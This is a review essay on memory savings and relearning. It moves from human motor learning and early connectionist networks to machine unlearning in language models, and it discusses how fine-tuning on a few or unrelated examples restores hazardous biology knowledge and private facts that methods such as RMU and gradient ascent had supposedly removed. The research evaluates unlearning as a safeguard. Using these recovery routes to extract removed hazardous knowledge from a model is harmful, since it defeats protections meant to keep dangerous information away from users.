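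Savings can also occur without a deliberate strategy. *Savings in Human Force Field Learning Supported by Feedback Adaptation* (2021) found that people resisted a familiar force better on their first movement after it returned. They had no explicit strategy, but their corrections during the movement already suited the force. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* (2026) distinguishes two implicit processes. Unintended changes in where people aim were faster the second time, while recalibration of the movement itself was slower. This could explain why some experiments with limited preparation time have found savings when Haith and colleagues did not.

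Even when savings are real, they may not come from a lasting memory. In *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning*, Hadjiosif and colleagues (2023) divided implicit learning into a part that faded within 60 seconds and a part that persisted. The part that faded led to savings but left no memory a day later, while the persistent part could still affect people's reaches after 24 hours but did not speed up relearning. Haith and colleagues had similarly found that, on hurried trials, people began the second day with a bias of about 3° left over from the first but adapted no faster.

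## Can relearning some old items restore others that were not practised?

In most savings tests, people relearn the material being tested. But someone who revises a few words of a forgotten language may find that other words come back too. They haven't restudied those words, so this looks like good evidence that the words were still in memory. Whether to expect such recovery depends on how a memory stores its contents.

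An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. To teach the network an association between an input and an output, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the output. The network uses the same weights for many associations, so training on one of them can change the others.

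### Retraining half of a damaged memory

Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described the effect in 1986 in a network that linked the spellings of words to their meanings. An online reconstruction, cybertronai's *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading*, trains a network on 20 random associations, sets half the weights to zero, and then retrains it on 18 of the associations. Accuracy on the other two partly returns.

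In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) trained a network on 100 pairs of random patterns, each a string of ten zeros and ones. After 1,300 passes through the set, it produced every output correctly. They then trained it on five new pairs for 400 passes, which made it worse at the original 100. When they retrained it on 50 of the old pairs, its performance on the other 50 at first improved almost as much as on the retrained ones. The result held even when they retrained the network on only ten pairs and left out 90.

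The patterns were random, so no rule connected the retrained pairs with the others. Hinton and Plaut argue that training on the five new pairs had pushed all the weights away from their old values, and that retraining on some of the old pairs pushed the weights back.

They calculated the size of the effect for a simpler network, with inputs connected directly to a single output and random noise added to the weights. Two random input strings of zeros and ones usually have some ones in the same places, so they use some of the same weights. At the start of retraining, a small step on one input-output pair improves another pair by an average of a quarter as much as a step on that pair itself. With 50 pairs in training, a pair left out gets 50 of these quarter-steps, worth 12.5 full steps. A pair in training gets 49 quarter-steps and one full step of its own, worth 13.25, so the pair left out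 improves 94% as much. With ten pairs in training, the figure is 77%.

The advantage shrinks as retraining continues. It also depends on how much the inputs overlap. If the inputs can be negative as well as positive, random patterns in a large network barely overlap, so retraining one pair does little for any other. But Hinton and Plaut point out that a larger network can hold more pairs, and many small contributions can still add up.

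### A network with two weights

The effect is easiest to follow in a network with two inputs, two weights and one output. The network multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to get the output. Suppose item 1 has inputs (1, 0) and should give 5, while item 2 has inputs (0.6, 0.8) and should give 7. Only the weights (5, 5) produce both outputs.

Forgetting then shifts the weights to (6, 6). Item 1 now gives 6, an error of 1, and item 2 gives 8.4, an error of 1.4. Retraining on item 2 alone changes the two weights in proportion to item 2's inputs until its output is 7 again, at weights of (5.16, 4.88). Item 1 then gives 5.16, so its error has fallen from 1 to 0.16 without any training on it.

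After some shifts, correcting item 2 makes item 1 worse. If forgetting moves the weights to (6, 4), correcting item 2 moves them to (6.12, 4.16), and the error on item 1 grows from 1 to 1.12. But when all directions are equally likely, correcting item 2 improves item 1 for about 61% of shifts, and the squared error on item 1 falls by 36% on average across all shifts. If the items used separate weights, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), correcting one would not affect the other.

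### When the lunch is free

In *Free-Lunch Learning*, Stone and Jupp (2007) worked out how often relearning some items restores others in networks of any size whose inputs connect directly to the output. They called the effect *free-lunch learning* because the unpractised items improve without being relearned. Their network has *n* weights. It learns two sets of associations, partly forgets both, and then relearns only the second set, which has n₂ members. They model forgetting as a random drift of the weights that is equally likely in every direction.

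On these assumptions, the first set is more likely to improve than to get worse. The probability is 68% in a network with two weights, averaged over random pairs of items, and it approaches certainty in large networks if each set stays a fixed proportion of the number of weights. When the inputs are random too, the expected reduction in squared error on the first set, as a share of the error that forgetting caused, is

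n₂ / n

In a network with 100 weights, relearning 50 associations removes half the error on the others. If the network has 1,000 weights, relearning 90 associations removes only 9%, because most of the drift in the weights is in directions that those 90 associations don't constrain.

This recovery can last until the end of relearning, unlike the brief early improvement in Hinton and Plaut's network. The two sets together can't have more members than there are weights, because the weights must satisfy both sets at once. Stone and Jupp also assume that outputs are weighted sums, and they acknowledge that the results may not apply to some networks with more complicated responses.

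Whether relearning some items restores others depends on the direction in which the weights change during forgetting. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, Stone and Jupp (2008) replaced random drift with a uniform decay of all the weights towards zero. Relearning one set of items then makes performance on the other set worse on average.

In the two-weight network, for example, suppose forgetting halves the weights from (5, 5) to (2.5, 2.5). Correcting item 2 then happens to reduce the error on item 1 from 2.5 to 0.4. But if the correct output for item 1 had been −5 instead of 5, the same correction would have increased the error from 2.5 to 4.6, because correcting item 2 raises the output of item 1 whether or not it should rise. Averaged over the two cases, the squared error increases from 6.25 to about 10.7.

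Jupp and Stone (2008), in *Free-lunch learning and directional distributions in artificial neural networks*, show that with 500 random associations in each set, relearning one set has at most a 0.8% chance of harming the other if the forgetting came from random drift. If it came from uniform decay, relearning has at most about a 2.4% chance of helping. So a failure to find recovery does not prove that the old associations have gone. Deliberate unlearning in a language model need not resemble either kind of forgetting, so these results don't predict what retraining such a model will do.

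### New learning can help too

One control is to train the network on something new instead of some of the old items. In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1995) found that new training sometimes restores old associations too, so their recovery does not always require relearning.

Harvey and Stone used the same design as Hinton and Plaut, with 100 random pairs followed by five new ones that disturbed the weights, but in the last stage they trained the network on five more new pairs. Of 380 runs, 241 performed better on the original 100 pairs after one pass than before the last stage. At some point after the fifth pass, this fell to fewer than half of the runs. When they disturbed the weights with random noise instead, 248 runs improved after the first pass, and more than half remained better throughout all 50 passes. These counts don't show how large the improvements were.

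The two-weight network can reproduce this brief recovery. Suppose it starts again from the shifted weights (6, 6) and is trained on a new item with inputs (0.8, 0.6) and a correct output of 5. As the new item's output falls from 8.4 towards 5, item 1's output falls from 6 to 3.28, passing through its correct value of 5 on the way. An experimenter would therefore see a recovery if training stopped early, but more damage if it ran to completion. If the new item's correct output were 9, item 1 would get worse from the start.

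Stone and Jupp proved that, when a network's weights drift randomly, relearning some old items restores the unpractised ones at least as much, on average, as learning new items does. Relearning moves the weights towards values that fit both the practised and unpractised old items, while learning new items moves them towards values that may be unrelated to either.

Hinton suggested another possible explanation to Harvey and Stone. Training might make a network's outputs less extreme, which would reduce large errors even without restoring any memory. For instance, if the correct answer is 1, an output of 0.5 has a smaller error than an output of 0. Performance on items that the network had never learned could improve in the same way.

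A network that learns a spelling rule from some words can apply it to others it has never seen. Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, therefore distinguished *recovery*, which depends on having learned the unpractised items before, from *generalisation*, which does not. They found recovery without generalisation in networks with a layer of hidden units between the inputs and outputs, but not in networks without one. When they varied the learning conditions, recovery was greater when the weights moved further back towards their original values. This movement is better evidence of surviving memory than a fall in error alone.

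### The scrambled keyboard

Hinton and Plaut predicted that people would show the effect if they learned two unrelated sets of associations together and then relearned one of them. But they noted that, with enough practice, networks tend to use different units for unrelated items, so relearning some would do little to restore the others. They also noted that even if the unpractised associations did get stronger, the relearned ones might come to mind first and block them.

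In *Predicting Spontaneous Recovery of Memory* (2001), Stone, Hunkin and Hornby had people learn the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard. After a period of forgetting, participants relearned some of the positions, and their performance on the remaining letters improved. Participants in a control condition learned new associations instead. According to Stone and Jupp, this group recovered less than those who relearned old associations, as the network analysis predicts.

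The control makes it unlikely that practice at learning positions or warming up to the task accounts for the whole improvement. But the conditions could differ because relearning helped people remember the other letters, or because learning something new interfered with remembering them. Another group that rested for the same length of time would help distinguish these explanations.

People can also work out answers on a keyboard by elimination. If a layout has ten letters on ten keys, someone who remembers nothing has a one in ten chance of guessing the position of a given letter. After relearning five of the letters, that person can rule out five keys and has a one in five chance for each of the others. A person who had never learned the other five letters would gain just as much. Having people learn new associations instead controls for this only if those associations rule out as many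 keys.

The relearned letters may also have helped people locate the others. Stone and Jupp mention an experiment in which people recalled a learned row of words better when some of the words were shown as cues in their original places than when the cues appeared elsewhere. They consider this consistent with the keyboard result, but note that it has no obvious counterpart in their network models. Recovery on a keyboard could therefore come from remembering its layout, so it need not show that the brain stores letters the way the networks store associations.

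### Evidence that relearning some items harms others

*What happens when we relearn part of what we previously knew?* (Atkins, 2001) compared two families of memory model. In the networks described above, training adjusts the weights until the whole set of items is right, so relearning part of the set should help the rest. In additive models, each item contributes separately to memory. The four additive models Atkins tested predicted that relearning some items would make the others harder to remember. A new study broadly supported the additive models.

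Stone and Jupp cite Atkins's paper as a case where recovery did not appear. Atkins had submitted it in April 1999, so it was not an attempt to repeat the keyboard experiment. Stone and Jupp think differences in materials and procedure may explain the conflicting findings, as some studies test recall and others test recognition.

Other experiments suggest that relearning some items could make the others harder to recall. In Anderson, Bjork and Bjork's *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting* (1994), people studied words in eight categories, such as fruit, and then practised recalling half the words in four of the categories. On a later test, they recalled fewer of the unpractised words in those four categories than words in the other four. Simply showing people some of the items they have learned can also reduce their recall of the rest, an effect called part-set cueing inhibition.

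Both procedures show that strengthening some memories can make related ones harder to retrieve, although neither is quite the same as relearning forgotten items. The human evidence doesn't support a general rule that relearning part of a set restores the rest.

Stone and Jupp also cite two treatment studies of people with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder, as evidence of recovery. But written words share spelling patterns, so the benefits of treatment on some words could generalise to others. Random letter positions avoid that particular problem.

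### Comparing unpractised items with items never learned

An unpractised old item may improve because of general practice, the process of elimination, a spelling rule or a second attempt at the test. As with ordinary savings, the decisive comparison is with never-learned items of equal difficulty, tested after the same practice.

In a hypothetical experiment, two groups learn a large set of word pairs and forget most of them. One group then relearns half of the set while the other rests. Afterwards, both groups study the remaining half once, mixed with new pairs, and take a test.

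| Before the mixed list | Remaining old pairs recalled | New pairs recalled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Relearning the other half | 52% | 35% | 17 points |

Relearning half of the set seems to raise recall of the remaining old pairs by 12 points and recall of new pairs by 10, so only the 2-point difference suggests that relearning revived the old memories. The 15-point difference between old and new pairs after rest is ordinary item-specific savings, which shows that the old memories had survived whether or not relearning the other half helped to restore them.

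Experiments on networks need the same comparison. A researcher can train two copies from the same starting weights, one on all the associations and the other on only those that will later be relearned, then disturb and retrain both in the same way. If the associations left out of retraining improve equally in both copies, the improvement is generalisation or a general change in the outputs. If they improve more in the copy that had learned them, the extra improvement depends on that earlier learning.

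Stone and Jupp predict that recovery in people should increase with the share of the old set they relearn. A simple test would confound recovery with practice, because relearning 40 pairs gives more practice than relearning 10. An experimenter could give the group relearning 10 pairs 30 new ones as well, but those might interfere with the old ones. Never-learned pairs in the final test would show how much general practice had helped each group, and a third group that relearned only the 10 pairs would show how much the new pairs had interfered.

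## What does it mean when fine-tuning on unrelated data restores unlearned knowledge?

Developers use unlearning to try to remove private details, copyrighted text or hazardous knowledge from a language model. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted text is usually too expensive, so they change the existing model. The unwanted text is called the *forget set*, and the *retain set* is a sample of what the model should still do well. One common method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights so that the model predicts the forget set worse. Another, called RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes text like that in the forget set.

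After unlearning, the model fails questions about the forget set. The knowledge may be gone or merely inaccessible, as it may be when a person can't recall a word pair. To find out, researchers *fine-tune* the model, which means training it briefly on more text (the *relearning set*), and then ask the questions again.

### Fine-tuning with and without the lost facts

When the relearning set comes from the forget set, the test resembles a savings experiment. Enough training would teach the model the material even if none of it had survived unlearning, so the evidence for survival is how quickly the model relearns it. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy on 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The original model answered 64.4% correctly, and RMU reduced this to 29.9% (guessing would give about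 25%). Fine-tuning on five examples from the forget set brought accuracy back to 62.4%.

Łucki and colleagues call this disproportionately fast. Judging that requires knowing how fast a model with no surviving knowledge would learn, because the number of training steps is weak evidence by itself. For example, in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), an edited model needed one step of direct training to reproduce a secret with high probability, while the unedited model, which had never lost the secret, needed two.

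The recovery on the biology test also amounted to about 410 questions, and five examples are unlikely to contain that many answers. Much of what returned was probably not in the new data.

When a model recovers unlearned facts after fine-tuning on data that leaves them out, the recovery is evidence that unlearning did not erase them. Two groups reported such recoveries in 2024. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, called the effect *benign relearning*. They pointed out that earlier researchers had often fine-tuned models on text that contained answers to the test questions. One group had used the first three Harry Potter books, from which any model would learn who Harry's friends are.

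To avoid this, Hu and colleagues used TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors. They trained a small model on the whole collection, then used gradient ascent to make it unlearn ten of the authors. Next, they fine-tuned it on questions that mentioned only one book by each author, and asked it to name the others. One author had written "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". After unlearning, the model answered that his other book was "Tensor Law". After 30 steps of fine-tuning on material that mentioned only "Promise by the Seine", it named "Le Petit Sultan".

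The success rate was 40% after 30 steps but 20% after 60. With too much fine-tuning, the model began to imitate the new data, and at 48 steps it produced "Promise by the River Algiers". A model that had learned only the relearning set produced none of the missing titles.

Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ten examples from the retain set, with these results on the biology questions:

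| Method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After fine-tuning | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 64.4% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 64.4% | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Refusal training | 64.4% | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

Negative preference optimisation is an unlearning method related to gradient ascent. Refusal training only teaches a model to decline certain questions, so it should not remove the knowledge behind the answers. The two unlearned models recovered much as the refusing one did, which is what we would expect if unlearning had also suppressed answers without removing the knowledge.

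The retain set excludes the tested facts but includes general biology, so the "unrelated" fine-tuning examples could still have come from the same broad field as those facts.

### Why general repair presupposes surviving knowledge

When people study old material again, practice or warm-up can explain savings even if they remember nothing of it. In benign relearning, the model does not see the lost facts again, so better general performance cannot supply a fact such as the title of an invented author's second book. If the title comes back, the model must have stored it, guessed it or inferred it from something else.

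Irion's experiment, in which naming colours helped people recall word pairs they seemed to have forgotten, is a closer parallel than savings. Unlearning may cause a model to produce strings of repeated symbols, start its answers in the wrong way or mishandle a whole topic, and a little ordinary fine-tuning may correct this. This *general repair* is the counterpart of warm-up, and it may well explain most benign relearning. It is compatible with the view that the knowledge survived, because a repaired model still needs the fact in order to state it.

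Guessing is an alternative to that view, but how plausible it is depends on the question. A model that guesses has a one in four chance of being right on a typical multiple-choice question and almost no chance of inventing "Le Petit Sultan". Some answers fall in between. For example, a relearned model answered "The Whispering Heart" when the real title was "The Whisper of Hearts". It may have retained a partial memory of the title or produced a typical title for a romantic novel. Hu and colleagues sensibly counted the answer as a failure.

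They also ran an artificial experiment in which the model could plausibly guess the answer. They trained a model on lists of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared as a pair, then made it unlearn those lists. Next, they fine-tuned it on lists cut off at "Anthony", so that it never saw "Mark" in the new data. The model produced the pair in all 100 tests when the pair had originally appeared seven times, and in none when it had appeared only once. "Mark" is a common name, but it is equally easy to guess in both cases, so the difference must come from how well the model had learned the pair before unlearning.

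Inference is harder to exclude with real facts, because they support one another. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) studied this in knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. Its models represent each person, place or thing as a list of numbers, which they use to rank possible facts by plausibility. Even a model retrained without the deleted facts partly recovered them during further training, because the remaining facts implied them. Fazel and colleagues therefore counted only the recovery beyond that of the retrained model. By this measure, a model treated with a leading unlearning method still regained about three quarters of the erased knowledge on one standard graph, under the further training that caused the most relearning.

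They explain the recovery as a form of repair. To make a deleted fact look implausible, the method changes the numbers that represent the two things the fact links, which also damages true facts about them. Further training on true facts moves the numbers back, and this restores the deleted fact too. Similarly, relearning some items restored others in the networks with shared weights.

The relearning set can also accidentally contain the unlearned facts. Researchers often ask another language model to write the text, and it may include an answer despite instructions to leave it out. Hu and colleagues added a second check to filter out such passages.

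### Does the text have to be about the same subject?

If fine-tuning restores knowledge by acting as a reminder of a topic, text closer to that topic should restore more. Hu and colleagues found some support for this using multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. An unlearned model scored 24.7%, and 25.1% after fine-tuning on gibberish. Fine-tuning on general text about the subject raised the score to 47.8%, and similar text in German raised it to 43.8%. Changing the weights was therefore not enough by itself to improve the score, and the new text did not need to be in the same language as the questions.

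Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more widely in BLUR, a benchmark with relearning sets at three levels of relevance. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, the most relevant text described the character, the next described wizards and magic in general, and the least relevant was "Lorem ipsum", a mock-Latin filler text. For facts about famous people, the levels were films and celebrities, car brands, and the same filler. The scores below measure how much of the original model's wording came back in the answers of models unlearned with gradient ascent.

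| Forgotten subject | After unlearning | Closest text | More distant text | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 29% | 49% | 35% | 29% |
| Hazardous science | 12% | 31% | 17% | 15% |
| Famous people | 18% | 29% | 27% | 16% |

The closest text restored the most in all three cases, and BLUR found much the same with two other unlearning methods. But the last row is odd because text about car brands has no obvious connection to facts such as where an actor went to university. It still restored almost as much as text about films and celebrities, and slightly more with negative preference optimisation.

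Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the comparison did not control for the number of training steps. Each model went through its relearning set once, so models with larger sets received more steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when the experimenters stopped.

They repeated the experiments with the same number of steps for every set and took the best score each model reached during training. Most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For Harry Potter, even the filler did about as well as the other two sets.

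Equalising the steps was clearly right, but taking the best score is more debatable, because the highest of 30 fluctuating scores will usually exceed the average even if nothing has improved. This inflates the result most for the most erratic condition, and not at all for the unlearned model, which has only one score. The new analysis weakens the evidence that relevance matters, but it could also make the filler look more effective than it was.

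### When wording returns without facts

Another reason to doubt the filler result is that both studies measured recovery by how much a model's answer overlaps with the original model's answer. BLUR takes the longest sequence of words that appears in both answers in the same order and divides its length by the length of the original model's answer.

Suppose the original answer is "Harry's birthday is July 31". A model that replies "Harry's birthday is March 4" gets the date wrong but scores 60% because it shares three of the five words, while a model that replies "July 31" scores only 40%. If unlearning had left the model producing nonsense, restoring its ability to write sentences could raise the score from 0% to 60% without restoring any facts.

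The results show signs of this. After unlearning, most of the Harry Potter models still scored 28% or 29%, so much of the overlap doesn't depend on recovery. A model unlearned with a method called SCRUB scored only 18%, and its text was far more unusual by the original model's standards. Filler moved the gradient-ascent and negative-preference models by less than one point but raised the SCRUB model to 30%, about where the other models already stood. It may have done so just by bringing the SCRUB model's writing back to normal.

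Hu, Kale and colleagues acknowledge that word overlap is a far from perfect measure and that judging meaning would take a lot of resources at this scale. Word overlap works better when the original answer is long and distinctive. In the 2024 study, Hu and colleagues made a model memorise passages from a Harry Potter novel, unlearned them, and then fine-tuned the model on general facts about the main characters. In one test, the model then completed a sentence with the exact 18 words from the book, which a general return of style can't explain. In another, it continued with memorised sentences from a different part of the passage. This largely counts as a failure under the overlap score, but it is also evidence that the text was still stored.

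Even a sound measure may detect only one form of access to knowledge. RMU lowered a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 52% to 31%, and benign fine-tuning brought it back to 48%. But when Hu and colleagues asked for written answers, fine-tuning raised the average quality only from 1.9 to 2.2 out of 10, compared with 5.9 before unlearning. Most of the written answers were a single repeated symbol. Fine-tuning had helped the model use the knowledge to choose answers but had done little to help it write them.

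### Questions in the same form about other people

Testing for an exact name avoids most of these problems, and Yoon and colleagues did this in a second experiment. They took a model trained on all 200 TOFU authors and made it unlearn ten. The test questions gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. An answer counted only if it contained that exact name.

One relearning set had other questions about the same authors, such as which awards they had won. The other had questions in the same form as the test, but about different authors whom the model was supposed to remember. To measure similarity of form, Yoon and colleagues counted how many single-character changes would turn one sentence into another and converted the count to a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity to the test questions averaged 0.23 for the same-author set and 0.45 for the same-form set.

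The same-form questions restored far more names under all three unlearning methods they tried. In one comparison, the model gave the following shares of the forgotten names:

| Fine-tuning steps | Same authors, other questions | Other authors, same form |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

There were only ten forgotten authors, so each name accounts for about ten percentage points, and the small differences between later steps mean little. The difference between the columns is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

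This result is more striking because the same-author questions contained the forgotten names. One asked where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the test asked for the name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. This relearning set was therefore not strictly free of the lost facts, yet it restored none of them in this comparison. The same-form questions contained only other people's names. A model that had never been trained on the ten authors produced none of their names after training on either set, so guessing and inference are poor explanations for the recovery.

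The experiment shows that form can matter more than subject, but not that form explains everything. Yoon and colleagues also apply their similarity measure to the BLUR texts. For Harry Potter, the description of the character scores 0.19 and the mock Latin 0.18. Any two texts in the same alphabet share some letters, and a difference this small can hardly account for what a model recovers.

### The missing first words

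Yoon and colleagues suggest that form matters so much in TOFU because many of the answers begin with nearly the same words, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning makes every word of these answers less likely, but most of the suppression falls on the shared opening, because it recurs, and less falls on the names, which differ between answers. Fine-tuning on other authors' names restores the opening, and the model can then produce the forgotten names again.

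In a test without any fine-tuning, the unlearned model supplied the correct name about 90% of the time when it was given the question and the opening words of the answer, up to where the name should come. It succeeded much less often when it had to begin the answer itself.

This is direct evidence of general repair. The model had mainly lost a way of starting the sentence, so anything that restores the start, whether fine-tuning or a prompt, will appear to restore the names. The repair is general because the opening isn't specific to any author, but the names can come only from what the model learned about those ten people.

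If this account is right, unlearning should be more thorough when suppressing one opening isn't enough. Yoon and colleagues had another model rephrase the test questions in many ways and used these versions for unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning, same-form fine-tuning no longer brought the names back. Supplying the opening words still drew out 30% of the names after 25 steps, but none later. Using the rephrased questions also did less damage to the model's other knowledge. It is less certain that the names were really gone, since a different kind of test might still find them.

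Another experiment used Harry Potter facts that a model had learned in its original training. Fine-tuning on questions about Frodo, Sherlock Holmes and other fictional characters restored good answers about Harry Potter. Fine-tuning on a description of Harry and his friends restored little, even though the description contained full or partial answers to five of the ten test questions.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the names, because another language model graded the answers for quality. One test question was about the ultimate message of the series, and the relearning set included an answer about friendship and perseverance in *The Lord of the Rings*. A model could get a good grade by repeating that answer for Harry Potter, without any knowledge of the books. Some grades ended up higher than before unlearning. Recovery alone would at most return a model to its original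 level, so the fine-tuning must also have made it better at answering questions.

### When performance improves on everything

General repair should also help with material that nobody tried to remove. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, saw unlearned knowledge return in a test with school science questions. They unlearned a biology topic on how genes produce traits, then fine-tuned on two neighbouring topics, classification and heredity. With most unlearning methods, accuracy on the unlearned topic fell below 40%, close to the 35% expected from guessing, then rose above 45% after one round of fine-tuning and to about 50% after five.

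Accuracy also rose on the retain set, which covered language and social science. Fine-tuning on text about heredity would not teach grammar, so it must have improved something broader, perhaps the ability to choose among the answer options. Wu and colleagues suggest that the subjects share features inside the model.

This makes the gain on the lost topic harder to interpret than the return of a name. The gain may come partly from surviving knowledge that the model can use again, partly from better guessing, and partly from new learning, since questions about heredity could help a model answer questions about genes and traits.

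Subtracting the retain-set gain from the forget-set gain would not separate topic-specific recovery from general repair. Suppose unlearning lowers accuracy from 80% to 75% on the retain set and from 64% to 36% on the forget set, and a single repair during fine-tuning then undoes all the damage. The gains are 5 and 28 points, so subtraction leaves 23 points that wrongly appear specific to the forgotten topic. It would also understate how much knowledge survived unlearning, because all 28 points reflect surviving knowledge.

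Wu and colleagues found that unlearning further subjects could restore some of a model's accuracy on one it had already unlearned. Unlearning biology reduced the model's accuracy on it from 64% to 36%, but this rose to 41% after it unlearned chemistry and 45% after physics. Training the model to fail at chemistry and physics is unlikely to have taught it biology. They found that the weight changes for unlearning the later subjects partly opposed those for unlearning biology. Each round also included training on the retain set, which may have repaired the model's general ability to answer questions.

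### When unrelated data restores nothing

Benign relearning does not always occur. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a small number of samples related to the forget set fully restored the lost knowledge, but irrelevant samples did not. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of a small model on TOFU, scored by how much of the forgotten material it could reproduce. After gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the retain set left the score at 0.19, while fine-tuning on the forget set raised it to 0.31. After negative preference optimisation, fine-tuning on the retain set lowered the score slightly.

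These results need not conflict with the experiment by Yoon and colleagues, in which names returned. Yoon and colleagues selected only the retained questions that matched the test, whereas a full retain set also contains many other kinds of questions. If benign relearning works through repair, the new data has to exercise whatever unlearning damaged, and unrelated text often won't.

A fact can survive unlearning even when unrelated training fails to bring it back. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, fifty steps of training on background text never raised the probability of the unlearned secret above 0.3%, but a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity detected the secret perfectly.

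## Which comparisons separate residual knowledge from fast new learning in language models?

Researchers can fine-tune a model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on the rest, instead of fine-tuning it on unrelated text or on the tested facts themselves.

### Testing facts left out of the fine-tuning

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) divided each forget set into five parts of 157 questions and made an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model unlearn all five. They then fine-tuned it on four parts, or 628 facts, and tested it on the fifth. One set contained questions about the years of major twentieth-century events. Knowing the year of one event is little help with another, so a correct answer on the held-out part must come from earlier training or a guess.

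Their strict standard for removal requires zero mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead, and a developer had trained a model and made it unlearn that date. If unlearning worked completely, that model's weights should differ only randomly from those of a model unlearned in our world.

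Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. They also fine-tuned the original model in the same way and calculated

recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model / held-out accuracy of the original model

using the accuracies after fine-tuning. For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% under every method, among models that had lost little of their other knowledge.

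Guessing inflates this ratio. The questions had four options, so a model with no knowledge would score about 25%. If the original model scored 70%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 36%. But the correction for guessing is small at high rates. An unlearned model with a recovery rate of 88% would score 61.6%, and subtracting 25 points from both scores would lower the rate only to 81%.

The test works only if training on some facts makes others accessible. This might happen only if unlearning hides a whole category at once, so Deeb and Roger built a harder case with invented people and random birth years. They trained half of the network's layers on the birth years, then trained the other half to hide some of them while still giving the rest. Accuracy fell to 35% on the hidden birth years, compared with 82% on the others. Fine-tuning on some of the hidden birth years brought accuracy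 on the other hidden ones back to 83%.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that facts hidden in separate parts of a network might not return together. A high score on held-out facts is therefore much better evidence that knowledge survived than a low score is that it was removed. The method also needs facts that don't imply one another, so it is unsuitable for testing a skill such as programming.

A later test, in *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025), recovered far less. The paper introduced JensUn, which trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions in a forget set while keeping its other outputs close to the original model's. The set had 100 questions about five historical topics, including the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, and the original model could answer 76% of them.

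After unlearning, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on two topics and tested it on the 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. At the original model's overall rate, it would have answered about 46 correctly. They also unlearned only the Salem witch trials and then retrained the model on some of the 20 questions. It recovered none of the 18 held-out answers after retraining on 2 questions, one of 15 after retraining on 5, and one of 10 after retraining on 10.

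Nine recovered answers out of 60 are hard to dismiss, because the questions asked for specific names, places and dates. But Singh and colleagues counted an answer as recovered if any of several rewordings of the question produced it. This makes surviving knowledge easier to detect, but it also gives a model several guesses, and a model that has stopped answering "No idea" will at least start guessing. A model that never learned the three topics, but was fine-tuned on the other two, would show how many of the nine were lucky guesses. The 51 missing answers are just as ambiguous, because the knowledge may be gone or well hidden.

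### Comparing with a model that never learned the material

A never-exposed model also provides the baseline that, as Deeb and Roger point out, tests of relearning speed usually lack. The obvious comparison is a ratio:

relearning-time ratio = steps the unlearned model needs / steps the never-exposed model needs

One such ratio, from work on image classifiers, is the *anamnesis index*. It is the number of steps the unlearned model needs to come within a chosen margin of the original model's accuracy on the forgotten classes, divided by the number needed by a model never trained on those classes. If unlearning removed everything, the ratio should be about 1. A much lower ratio suggests that something survived, and a higher one means that the unlearned model learns the classes more slowly than the other model. The index is equivalent to R/N in the new-item control, except that N comes from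 a different learner.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compared four small language models trained on Wikipedia. They trained the first without articles classified as biology (the weak filter) and the second without those or articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science (the strict filter). The third learned biology and then unlearned it with RMU. For the fourth, they confined biology to a dedicated part of the network during training and then deleted that part, a method they call selective gradient masking. They fine-tuned all four on a mixture of biology and other text until each predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. The ratios below are calculated from their step counts.

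| Model | Steps needed | Ratio to weak filter | Ratio to strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 1.08 | 1 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 1.08 | 1 |

The RMU model needed about a seventh as many steps as the filtered models, so fast new learning cannot account for most of its recovery. The masked model took as long as the filtered ones, but it was also slightly worse at general text, which might have slowed it down. Shilov and colleagues therefore compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when they were equally weak at general text. Late in fine-tuning, the masked model learned biology much as the weakly filtered one did.

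The two filters also show that a never-exposed model may still know some biology. Medical articles contain some biology, so the weakly filtered model had a small head start. The strict filter removed more of that biology, but it also removed related knowledge that could make biology easier to learn.

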